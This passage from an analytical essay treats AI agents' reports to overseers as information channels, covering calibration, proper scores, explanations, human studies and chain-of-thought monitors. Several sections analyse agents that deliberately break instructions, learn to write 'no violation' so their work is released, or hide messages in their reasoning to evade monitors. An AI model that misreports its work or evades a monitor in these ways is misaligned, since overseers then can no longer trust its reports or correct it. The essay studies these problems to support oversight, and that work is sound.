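Now suppose the 10–90 agent starts to exaggerate, writing "1%" where it used to write "10%" and "99%" where it used to write "90%". It is no longer calibrated, but an overseer who knows about the change loses no information, because they can read "1%" as "10%" and "99%" as "90%". The Blackwell order depends on how often each statement occurs in each state, not on the statement's content, so this 1–99 agent still dominates the 40–60 agent.

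An overseer who believes the agent's reports without consulting the table can do worse than one who has no reports. At c = 0.05, an overseer who believes "1%" releases the work. The true risk is 10%, so the average loss from releasing is 0.10, which is 0.05 more than the loss from an audit. Half of the runs carry that label, so these releases add 0.025 to the average loss per run. The total is 0.075 per run, compared with 0.05 for an overseer who ignores the agent and audits everything.

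At an audit cost of c = 0.2, the same exaggeration does no harm, because 1% and 10% are both below c and the overseer releases the work either way. A wrong number changes the decision only when c lies between the stated probability and the true one.

For an overseer with a conversion table, the 1–99 agent is at least as good as the 40–60 agent at every audit cost. But it is worse for an overseer who has no table and an audit cost of c = 0.05, because that overseer would have audited every run on the 40–60 agent's advice and lost only 0.05.

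### Splitting a score

A proper score, which rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, penalizes both bad numbers and poor information. DeGroot and Fienberg show that every such score splits into a part for each. The Brier score is the easiest case. Take all the runs in which an agent states x, and suppose that a share r of them contain a violation. Their average squared error is

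r(1 − x)² + (1 − r)x² = (x − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term (x − r)² is the calibration loss, which is zero if the agent states the right number for this group. The term r(1 − r) is the refinement loss, which depends only on how the agent has grouped the runs and is zero if all the runs in this group turned out the same way. Averaging each term over all the agent's statements gives the total calibration and refinement losses.

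| Agent | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1–99 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| 40–60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "50%" every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The 25–75 average | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The 25–75 average has the worst calibration and the best Brier score in the table. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would prefer the agent that always writes "50%".

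For other proper scores, the refinement loss is the score the agent would get if it stated the true rate r for each group, and the calibration loss is the extra penalty for stating x instead. Garbling can never reduce the refinement loss under any proper score, but it can reduce the total loss because the probabilities stated in a garbled report may be better calibrated.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, warns that a score may rank two miscalibrated forecasters in either order, even if one is sufficient for the other. Suppose the 10–90 agent exaggerates further and writes "0.1%" and "99.9%". Its Brier score is still 0.100, far better than the 40–60 agent's 0.24. But its logarithmic score is 0.692, slightly worse than the 40–60 agent's 0.673 and almost as bad as the 0.693 of an agent that writes "50%" every time. The logarithmic score penalizes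 confident mistakes so heavily that the agent gets almost no credit for its information.

### More than two outcomes

Bröcker extends the split to any finite number of outcomes, such as clean runs, mistakes and deliberate violations. For any strictly proper score where lower is better,

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequencies. Resolution measures how far the true frequencies after each statement vary around those overall frequencies. Reliability is the calibration loss, so lower is better. For the 10–90 agent's Brier score, uncertainty is 0.25, resolution is 0.16 and reliability is 0. Bröcker proves that if one forecaster is sufficient for another, the first has at least as much resolution as the second under every strictly proper score.

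Calibration is more demanding with three outcomes than with two. Suppose an agent reports a 20% chance that a run contains a mistake and a 10% chance that it contains a deliberate violation, when the true figures are 10% and 20%. The combined 30% is correct, so an overseer can rely on it when deciding whether to audit, but the separate figures would mislead an overseer deciding whether to suspend the agent. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that calibration for the full list of outcomes guarantees calibration for any grouping of them, but calibration for a grouping doesn't guarantee calibration for the full list.

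Refinement also carries over from the full list to its groupings. DeGroot and Fienberg looked for a set of yes-or-no comparisons that would establish refinement for the full list, but did not find one. The example of the agents reporting on three software modules, one of them faulty, shows that no such set exists. If each module is equally likely to be the faulty one, the naming agent is more refined than the eliminating agent about whether any particular module is faulty, but the eliminating agent is still better for choosing which module to ship.

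### Why calibration alone is a weak test

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) treats forecasting as two tasks, sorting cases into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. Calibration tests only the second task, so it doesn't measure the sorting, which is where Foster and Hart think expertise lies.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomized procedure using only past forecasts and outcomes can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes are. A coding agent could achieve excellent calibration this way from a record of its old statements and audit results, but its report might be useless to an overseer because the agent never looked at the run it was reporting on.

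Wrong labels are also easy for the reader to fix. After the runs, an evaluator can replace each stated probability with the frequency of violations that followed it. This keeps the sorting the same and removes the calibration loss, so the Brier score improves by exactly that amount. Foster and Hart call this improvement "calibeating" the original forecaster, and they prove that a running tally achieves almost the same result without hindsight. If 4 of the 40 earlier runs in which the agent wrote "1%" had a violation, the overseer reads its next "1%" as 10%. The guarantee holds in the long run for any sequence of statements and outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary.

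The tally requires the overseer to find out what happened in each run. Someone who releases every run marked "1%" may never learn that a tenth of them contained violations. They would have to audit some of those runs at random, even though their current numbers don't justify the audits.

Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone. This is good advice if one forecaster is clearly more refined, but when neither is, as with reports A and B, the ranking can depend on which proper score the evaluator uses. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) gives an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters, in which one does better on the Brier score and the other does slightly better on the spherical score, another standard proper score.

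If a forecaster's calibration loss shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every bounded proper score. Foster and Hart connect calibration to decisions by measuring regret, the amount a reader could have gained by using the best possible conversion table instead of the stated numbers. For any decision, the regret equals the calibration loss under the score defined by that decision's payoffs. In the example at c = 0.05, an overseer who trusts the 1–99 agent's numbers has a regret of 0.025 per run. That agent's Brier calibration loss was only 0.008, so a loss that looks negligible to an evaluator can be three times as large for a particular overseer.

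These results mean that a reader can safely take a calibrated report at face value whatever decision they face, because converting its stated probabilities to other values would not have served them better. How much they gain from the report depends on its refinement.

### What recalibration leaves unused

A conversion table can correct an agent's stated probabilities, but it can't recover information the agent left out of them. Suppose an agent reports a 50% chance of a violation for every run. Half of its runs are database migrations, of which 90% contain a violation, and the other half are documentation edits, of which 10% do. The agent is calibrated overall, so recalibration changes nothing. An overseer who notices the type of job can still do as well as with an agent that reports 90% for migrations and 10% for edits.

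The difference is called the grouping loss, a term that Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, credits to Kull and Flach. The Brier score then has three parts:

Brier score = refinement loss with all the available information + grouping loss + calibration loss of the stated number

For the agent that always writes "50%", these are 0.09, 0.16 and 0, which add up to 0.25. The grouping loss is the average squared gap between the probability given everything observable and the probability given the agent's number alone.

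Tasche describes how the problem arises in a common practice, where developers train a model to produce a score and then fit a curve that converts the score to a probability. Fitting the curve is much easier than estimating the probability from all the data because it involves only one variable, but it can use only the information that is still in the score. No information is lost if the score ranks cases in exactly the same order as their true probabilities, but developers rarely know whether it does.

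The grouping loss is zero exactly when the stated number is sufficient for the information behind it. Tasche proves that this holds exactly when an overseer who sees only the number can do as well, at every audit cost, as one who sees all of that information. Accurate, calibrated classifiers can still have high grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives examples.

Something similar can happen within a single task. An agent's confidence should change as it reads more files or runs more tests, but *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) shows that calibration constrains only the average confidence for each problem, not whether confidence changes with the evidence. Language models can also lose information when they put their confidence into words. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stated confidence as a lossy channel from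 the model's internal confidence. If a model writes "90%" for almost everything, recalibrating its stated confidence can't recover the differences between those cases.

An evaluator can look for grouping loss by splitting runs with the same stated probability by something the overseer can see, such as job type or log length. If violation rates differ between the subgroups by more than chance would explain, the stated probability leaves out useful information. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since a different split might have revealed one.

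### Do people correct the numbers they read?

Much of this depends on whether real overseers mentally convert an AI's stated confidence into the actual chance that it is right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question, along with its confidence, and asked them to judge whether the answer was right. The question was which color of dots was more numerous. Unknown to the participants, the numbers were equal, so the stated confidence was their only clue. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

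People learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. In the last ten trials, they were right 87% of the time with an overconfident AI and 88% with an underconfident one, compared with 86% when the confidence was not shifted. They had much more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants in that group never learned the pattern. Reports from an agent that always says the opposite of the truth have full value in theory, but many human readers would probably fail to use them.

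The conditions were unusually favorable to learning. Participants got immediate feedback on every trial, the AI was wrong half the time, and an ideal observer could have scored 97%. An overseer would learn far more slowly from an agent that rarely breaks instructions, especially when the overseer seldom finds out that it has.

Other experiments suggest that people don't take even calibrated probabilities at face value. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In a separate experiment, people decided whether to approve loans. People's decisions followed the model's predictions more closely when the researchers calibrated the probabilities and then exaggerated them, to offset people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Calibration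 alone did not have this effect. People reported the same level of trust for every version. However, the researchers measured how closely decisions tracked predictions, and a closer match does not necessarily mean lower losses.

### A miscalibrated display that taught calibration

The blood-cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, from November 2026, seems to support giving people miscalibrated predictions. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an AI model's prediction after each judgment instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells without feedback or AI.

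Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate, in one of three formats. The first group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model and had a calibration loss of 0.036. The second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which had a loss of 0.005. More than 80% of these were either at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the labels "blast" and "non-blast".

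Only the original, miscalibrated display improved people's own calibration. The calibration loss of their estimates fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in that group and hardly changed in the others. Participants started out far too certain. Almost half of their estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. The original display was more cautious and gave them an example of less extreme judgment, whereas the recalibrated display showed estimates even more extreme than their own.

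In Foster and Hart's terms, people improved their labels without getting much better at sorting. Accuracy rose by three or four percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. Informativeness by Blackwell's criterion, which reflects only changes in sorting, rose slightly, but no more with either probability display than with bare labels. The researchers made this exploratory comparison by reading a graph, without a statistical test, so they could have missed a small difference.

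These findings don't mean that an overseer should see overcautious probabilities while deciding whether to audit. Participants gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's prediction, and the final test didn't include the AI, so nobody made a decision while looking at a prediction. Apart from rounding, the original and recalibrated probabilities carry the same information, because recalibration moved them away from 50% without changing their order. An overseer with a conversion table would do equally well with either, but one who takes the probabilities at face value would do better with the recalibrated ones.

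For displays that people do use while deciding, the evidence, if anything, favors showing more confidence. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it should have been, perhaps because they had been giving its advice too little weight. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to consider the reader too, because people can learn the best way to use an AI's confidence more efficiently when it aligns with their confidence in their own predictions.

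The blood-cell result matters more for overseers who must sometimes judge runs without help. Working with an extremely confident agent, even a calibrated one, might leave them as overconfident as before, though the experiment covered only novices, one task and one session. The researchers recommend keeping the model's calibrated probability available and disclosing any altered version. A company could do this by training its reviewers with cautious probabilities and showing them the calibrated ones when they decide what to audit.

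## Explanations and what the overseer already knows

An overseer usually has evidence beyond the prior by the time a report arrives. This may include the agent's code, its log of actions and the results of automated tests. A report that only repeats what this evidence shows does not help the overseer, however accurate it is. This matters most for explanations, because agents often explain work that the overseer can inspect directly.

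### Added value

The added value of a report is the further fall in expected loss when an overseer gets it on top of what they already have, assuming that they make the best use of everything. If K is what they already have and R is the report, then

added value of R = (lowest expected loss with K alone) − (lowest expected loss with K and R together)

Amin and colleagues call this the marginal value. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures it when K is a decision a person made without help.

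A report's added value can be much lower or much higher than its value on its own. An evaluator can't work out the added value from the report's two rates alone, since the filtered copy adds nothing to report A, while a second agent with the same rates but independent mistakes adds value.

Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of added value to stand-alone value can be any number from zero upward. Their example of a rare disease also works for rare violations. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a violation. An automated test and an agent's report each have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent. One warning raises the probability of a violation to only 6.5%, so an overseer with an audit cost of 0.1 would ignore it. Two warnings raise the probability to 83%. Either source has no value to this overseer alone, but adding one to the other removes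 43% of the expected loss.

Conversely, if an AI system gets better at what its reader already knew, its own score rises but its added value barely changes.

### Two experts who are perfect together

DeGroot gives an example with two experts, restated here for violations. Each expert puts the probability of a violation at either 1/4 or 3/4, and a violation occurs exactly when they disagree.

| | Second expert says 1/4 | Second expert says 3/4 |
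|---|---|---|
| First expert says 1/4 | 9/16 of runs, no violations | 3/16 of runs, all violations |
| First expert says 3/4 | 3/16 of runs, all violations | 1/16 of runs, no violations |

Both experts are calibrated. On average, out of every 16 runs, the first expert says 1/4 in 12, and 3 of those contain a violation, so the violation rate is 3/12, or 1/4. The first expert says 3/4 in the other 4 runs, and 3 of those contain a violation, so the rate is 3/4. The same holds for the second expert because the table is symmetric.

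The two experts state the same probabilities equally often, so they rank equally in the Blackwell order. An overseer who hears both always knows whether there was a violation, but an evaluator who looked only at that ranking might drop one as a duplicate. At an audit cost of 0.3, one expert is worth 0.0375 per run and the pair is worth 0.1875. The second expert adds 0.15, four times what they are worth alone.

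This happens because the meaning of one expert's number depends on the other's. A 3/4 from the second expert proves there was a violation if the first expert says 1/4, but proves there was none if the first also says 3/4.

Guo, Wu and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which two signals are independent coin tosses and the state is whether they differ. Each signal is worth nothing alone, so an evaluator who tested them one at a time would discard both. The researchers suggest crediting each signal with its Shapley value, its added value averaged over the possible sets of other signals. Each toss then gets half the credit.

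An evaluator can rank two reports for overseers who already have K by using the dominance test to compare K plus one report with K plus the other at every audit cost.

### When an explanation adds nothing

Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation that depends only on a model's input and output has no added value, in any decision problem, for an ideal reader who can already see both. Such an explanation might highlight important words in the input or list similar past cases.

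The proof uses garbling in both directions. Anyone who has x, y and z can delete z, so the bundle without the explanation is a garbling of the bundle with it. In the other direction, someone who has x and y can work out z and attach it. If E is the rule that produces the explanation, then

P(x, y, z | state) = P(x, y | state) × (1 if z = E(x, y), otherwise 0)

The last factor doesn't depend on the state, so it is a valid garbling matrix with entries of 0 and 1. Each bundle is therefore a garbling of the other. By Blackwell's theorem, each is at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem, so they have equal value. The proof also works if the explainer uses randomness that is independent of the state.

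For the same reason, an ideal reader learns nothing from a model's output if they already have everything that went into it. So an ideal overseer who has the instructions, the full log and the finished code would learn nothing from a summary that the agent wrote from the same material.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that expecting such an explanation to help means assuming that its readers don't make the best use of what they already see. That is usually a safe assumption about people. The explanation can't supply missing facts, so its benefit depends on what a particular reader would otherwise have overlooked, and an evaluator has to measure that.

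### What an agent may know about itself

The proof fails if the explanation depends on something that the overseer can't see and that is related to the state. Then P(z | x, y, state) varies with the state, and no one can reproduce z from x and y alone. Self-reports can meet this condition because a model may draw on its own internal processing, which the log doesn't record.

Suppose the overseer's log identifies all 200 violations by the agent that breaks instructions by mistake in 150 of 1,000 runs and deliberately in 50, but doesn't show whether the agent overlooked an instruction or read it and disregarded it. The overseer must decide whether to suspend the agent. If leaving a deliberately disobedient agent at work does 1 unit of harm, suspending the agent does 0.3. Only a quarter of the violations are deliberate, so the overseer never suspends the agent and loses an average of 0.05 units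 per run.

Suppose the agent, when asked, admits to having seen and ignored the instruction in 60% of the deliberate cases and 4% of the mistakes. An admission raises the probability of disobedience from 25% to 83%, and any other answer lowers it to 12%. Suspending the agent only after an admission cuts the loss to about 0.031, so the explanation adds 0.019 per run to the value of a complete log. A perfect report of intent would add 0.035.

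An agent's explanation adds value only if it varies with what happened inside the agent; access to its internal processing isn't enough. An agent that reads its own transcript and composes a plausible story is in the same position as an outside commentator, and the redundancy result applies to it in full. One test is to have another model explain the same transcript. If the agent's explanation leads to no better decisions than the other model's, there is no evidence that the agent drew on its internal processing.

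The exception also depends on what the overseer can see. An overseer with the model's weights and unlimited computing power could in principle recompute the model's internal processing, so even an honest explanation of it would be redundant for them.

### Three ways to measure an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose three measures for explanations that people will use in a decision.

The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reader does when they see everything about each case than when they know only the prior. It is the same for every explanation and shows whether the decision leaves any room for improvement. The researchers also calculate how much of this value an ideal reader could get from the explanation alone. They first group similar texts so that they have enough cases to estimate from.

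The human-complementary value is the part of that gap that people's unaided decisions don't already cover. To find it, the researchers collect decisions from people who haven't seen the explanation, and work out how well an ideal reader could do using only those decisions. This method counts knowledge people have but use badly as already covered.

The behavioral value is the actual change in people's performance when they receive the explanation. An experimenter can measure it by giving the explanation to a random half of them. The behavioral value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the prior, but then telling them the prior might have helped just as much.

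The researchers used these measures to reanalyze two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided judgments captured at most about a fifth of what an ideal reader could get from the text, leaving much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that mattered most to an AI model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals for real and random highlights overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as closer reading.

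In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. An ideal reader could have learned almost nothing from the explanations that they couldn't already infer from people's unaided judgments. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method would have predicted the small effect on accuracy, although they had the results before they applied it. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

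### An audit with a simulated judge

The third test was closer to an overseer's work. The researchers trained two language models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them. A judge saw a prompt and the text one of the models had produced, and had to decide whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular pattern in the text. Each explanation described one to five of the most important features in plain language.

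An ideal reader got about 96% of the available value from three features and almost nothing more from a fourth and fifth. The actual judge, standing in for a person, was another language model, Qwen3-14B. It gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three and 4 points from five. Its accuracy kept rising after the ideal reader's had leveled off, so it was not using much of the information in the shorter explanations. It is unknown whether people would do the same. Qwen3-14B had also written the descriptions of the features, which may have made them easier for it to follow.

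The redundancy result doesn't clearly apply to this audit, because the features come from inside the model whose training is in question, and two models can produce the same text from different internal activity. The features could therefore contain information that is not in the text. The researchers' estimate would miss that information, because their method of grouping texts assumes that the explanation is a garbling of the other evidence.

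### Equally accurate models with different added value

Guo, Wu and colleagues tested whether people benefit more from a model with higher added value when accuracy is held constant. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI model's estimate. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of renovation and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One model used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four facts that people could interpret.

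The models' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the six-fact model added more value because it used information that people couldn't. For an ideal reader who already had a person's estimate, it would cut the average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the four-fact model.

Some participants saw only the model's estimate. Others also saw an explanation from SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. A third group saw the SHAP explanation with highlights on the facts that accounted for most of the model's added value. The table shows how many percentage points people's average error fell.

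| What people saw with the estimate | Six-fact model | Four-fact model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP explanation | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP explanation with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The researchers conclude that people improved more with the model that had more added value. But across all three groups, the improvements were 6.24 and 5.96 points, and their own test found no significant difference (p = 0.555). The six-fact model had a clear advantage only when highlights showed people where it had information they lacked. Without the highlights, people apparently didn't realize that its estimate deserved more weight. The highlights seem to have backfired with the four-fact model, which had less information to add.

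Added value was again an imperfect guide to how much people improved in four tasks that the researchers reanalyzed from an earlier experiment. Judging art had the highest added value and the largest improvement. But people improved less than half as much on a task based on census data as on one about cities, even though the census task had more added value.

### A Blackwell order among X-ray models

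In the same paper, Guo, Wu and colleagues asked which of five AI models would add the most to radiologists' reports. The models predicted heart problems from chest X-rays, with blood tests as the ground truth. The researchers calculated each model's added value at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which amounts to comparing the models at about 100 audit costs.

VisionTransformer had the highest added value at every threshold, and Inception v3 had the lowest. A hospital could therefore choose VisionTransformer without first agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm. The models' accuracy scores were close together, so they would have been a weak basis for this choice.

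The ranking may depend on how the researchers represented the radiologists' knowledge. They reduced each written report to a list of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain. Radiologists know more than these lists contain, and some of what the models appeared to add may already have been in the original reports.

The same paper shows that people can gain much less from information than it offers. In an experiment on detecting fake videos with 5,524 participants, an AI model's predictions contained about 65% of all the value available, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their revised judgments contained about 30%, roughly half of what they would have achieved by copying the model.

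### Usable information

An ideal reader makes the best use of a report however long or obscure it is. A real overseer has limited time, memory and skill, and can carry out only some of the possible rules for turning reports into actions. In 2020, Xu and colleagues introduced the idea of usable information, which measures how much a signal helps a reader who is restricted to a given set of rules. They used the logarithmic score, but the idea works for any loss:

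usable value = (lowest loss from the allowed rules without the signal) − (lowest loss from the allowed rules with it)

Processing a signal, such as decrypting a file, can increase its usable value without adding new facts. DeGroot's experts provide another example. Suppose each audit adds 0.3 to an overseer's loss, and the overseer has time to read only one message per run. If that message is one expert's number, the loss is 0.2625. If it comes from an assistant that has read both numbers and reports whether they agree, the loss falls to 0.1125. The assistant's message would add nothing for an ideal reader who had both numbers, but it is worth an extra 0.15 per run to this overseer.

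Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't apply to readers with limited time or ability, who may be unable to carry out the garbling that its proof relies on. A 10,000-line log is at least as informative as any summary of it, but an overseer with five minutes may make far better decisions with the summary.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several ways an explanation can help a reader. It can replace hard-to-interpret evidence with something easier to understand. It can also help people judge whether to trust the model, if they compare its reasons with their own understanding of the case. But this comparison helps only people who already know something about the subject. Someone with no basis for judging the answer or the reasons needs to be told directly how likely the answer is to be right.

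Background knowledge plays a similar part in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (Taşkesen, 2026). In its model, a reader can use a message only if they have already learned the concepts it depends on; otherwise it is noise to them. In effect, a reader who knows more receives a better report in Blackwell's sense, even when the text is the same. Training can also have sudden effects, because a learner who is one concept short may gain nothing from the lessons so far. A company with a small training budget might therefore do better to train a few overseers fully than to give all of them half the course.

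### Ideal and actual monitors

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check this chain of thought for signs of misconduct. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares actual monitors with an ideal one. The ideal monitor can calculate exactly how likely the monitored model is to produce each output after any piece of reasoning, and can recognize misconduct in the output as well as anyone could.

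The uplift from the chain of thought is the ideal monitor's accuracy minus that of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. This is the added value of the reasoning for someone who considers all errors equally bad. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 × I)

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the misconduct, given the prompt, in natural-log units. If I is 0.02, for example, the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

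Reasoning that helps predict the output may still be useless to the monitor. An agent's chain of thought might reveal which algorithm it will use but nothing about whether it will tamper with the tests.

An actual monitor can be less accurate than the ideal one for two reasons. It may misunderstand what the agent's reasoning will lead to, which the researchers call the information gap, or it may fail to recognize misconduct even when it knows the output, which they call elicitation error. They measure both as average Kullback–Leibler divergences and prove that

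shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for now, because current models are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning. Elicitation error can arise when misleading justifications distract a monitor or planted instructions hijack it. If an agent did learn to hide messages this way, a copy of the same agent would be the best reader because it would have no information gap, but an overseer who distrusts the agent has reason to distrust the copy too.

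In this model, misconduct depends only on the prompt and the output, as when code bypasses its tests. An ideal monitor that has the output therefore gains nothing from the chain of thought. The reasoning is useful only to a monitor that has to act before the output arrives, or that can't detect what is wrong with the output. If the overseer wants to know about intent, which the output may not reveal, even an ideal monitor could benefit from the reasoning.

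### Counting the same evidence twice

Even readers who understand each report perfectly can draw wrong conclusions when they combine them. One cause is correlation neglect, the mistake of treating reports as independent when they share some evidence.

Suppose an overseer with an audit cost of 0.03 gets report A. Even after "no violation", the risk is 5.3%, so the overseer audits every run and loses 0.03 per run. Now a second agent passes on a copy of the report, and the overseer mistakes it for independent confirmation. After two reports of "no violation", the overseer puts the risk at 1.2% and releases the work. This saves 760 audits per 1,000 runs but misses 40 violations, so the copy, which has no added value, raises the loss to 0.047 per run.

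Amin and colleagues separate the two effects. For squared error, the logarithmic score and some related losses, they prove that

actual gain = added value − misuse penalty

For squared error, the misuse penalty is the average squared gap between the estimate the reader should have made and the one they made. The report does harm when this penalty exceeds the added value.

They then work out when this happens to a reader who ignores all overlap. In their model, the reader estimates an unknown quantity from a prior, their own evidence and an AI report, all with normally distributed errors. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the reader's, the report always helps. If more than half overlaps, the report helps only if it is precise enough, and otherwise does harm.

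For example, suppose the prior and the reader's own evidence are equally precise, the AI report is half as precise as either, and the reader already knows three quarters of the report's evidence. If the prior has a variance of 1, the reader's expected squared error is 0.50 without the report. With the report, an ideal reader would reduce the error to 0.49, but a reader who ignores the overlap would raise it to 0.52. This could realistically happen to an overseer who reads a log and then the agent's summary of it. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

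Other kinds of dependence can do even more damage. An overseer who treats DeGroot's two experts as independent will put the probability of a violation at 62.5% when they disagree, although it is actually 100%, and at 93.75% when both say 3/4, although it is actually zero. With an audit cost of 0.7, this overseer releases every run that contains a violation and audits only clean ones, for a loss of 0.419 per run. The loss would be 0.3625 with one expert's report and 0.375 with no report. So an overseer can do worse with two reports that together reveal the truth than with none.

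### When people trust themselves too much

People can also misuse a report by giving too much weight to their own judgment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a 2024 fact-checking experiment in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

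People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. But when the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they contributed something of their own. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy the AI, although an ideal reader would never do worse than the AI alone.

In the study, participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but far too much to their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this reduced the quality of their evidence only slightly.

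Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be.

| What people see | People judge every statement | AI decides when it is confident |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's probability | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| No probability for the individual statement | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Showing people the AI's probability is useful if they have to judge every statement. If the AI can decide the clear cases alone, showing its probability for the rest gains only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, even the best division of work would be negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

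### Why more information can do harm

How a more informative report affects limited readers depends on the shape of the curve that plots how often readers are right against the probability the report gives them. A more informative report spreads these probabilities further apart. For an ideal reader with independent evidence, the curve is convex, meaning it bends upward, so the spread raises average accuracy or leaves it unchanged.

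A more informative report can make a limited reader less accurate. Suppose people investigate carefully when a report gives a probability of 50%, and are right 85% of the time. When it gives 20% or 80%, they investigate less and are right 80% of the time. Replacing a report that always gives 50% with one that gives 20% or 80% equally often provides more information but lowers their accuracy from 85% to 80%. An ideal reader could avoid this loss by investigating as carefully as before.

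In the fact-checking experiment, the curve was roughly convex, so people did best when shown the AI's full probability for any statement left to them. Agarwal and colleagues cite research with different results, including an experiment in which people were more accurate when the AI's signal was less precise. There is no general answer, so an evaluator has to measure the curve for the readers in question.

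The method used by Agarwal and colleagues can compare many possible reports without testing each one on people. They tested five arrangements in a second experiment, and every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The method assumes that readers' accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when the reader and the AI rely on the same evidence. There was little overlap in the fact-checking task, where the correlation between people's unaided judgments and the AI's was at most 0.2 after the researchers controlled for whether each statement was true. The overlap is likely to be much greater when an overseer and an agent have read the same log.

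## Reporters that respond to how they are scored

Blackwell's theorem compares report channels on the assumption that their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same whatever the overseer does with the reports. That assumption is safe for a thermometer but less safe for an AI agent. Developers train agents on people's reactions to the agents' work, so an agent whose admissions lead to audits may learn to make fewer of them.

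Suppose training has made an agent prefer that its work be released, whether or not the run contains a violation. If the overseer released the work after "no violation" and audited it after "violation", the agent would write "no violation" every time. The overseer would then learn nothing from the report and, at an audit cost of c = 0.08, would go back to auditing every run. The report therefore has no value to this overseer, even if the agent knows exactly what it did.

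### Cheap talk

An agent can convey more information when its interests partly overlap with the overseer's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies cheap talk, meaning messages that the reader cannot verify and that affect the sender only through how the reader responds. Suppose an agent knows what share ω of the review budget a run needs, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The overseer wants to spend exactly ω, but the agent prefers ω + b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the share spent and the share it prefers.

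If the overseer believed the agent's number, the agent would add b to it. If the overseer subtracted b, the agent would add 2b, and so on. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the agent reveals only which of several intervals contains ω, and the overseer spends the midpoint of that interval. If ω falls exactly on the boundary t between two intervals, the agent has to be indifferent between their midpoints, a₁ and a₂, so

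t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2

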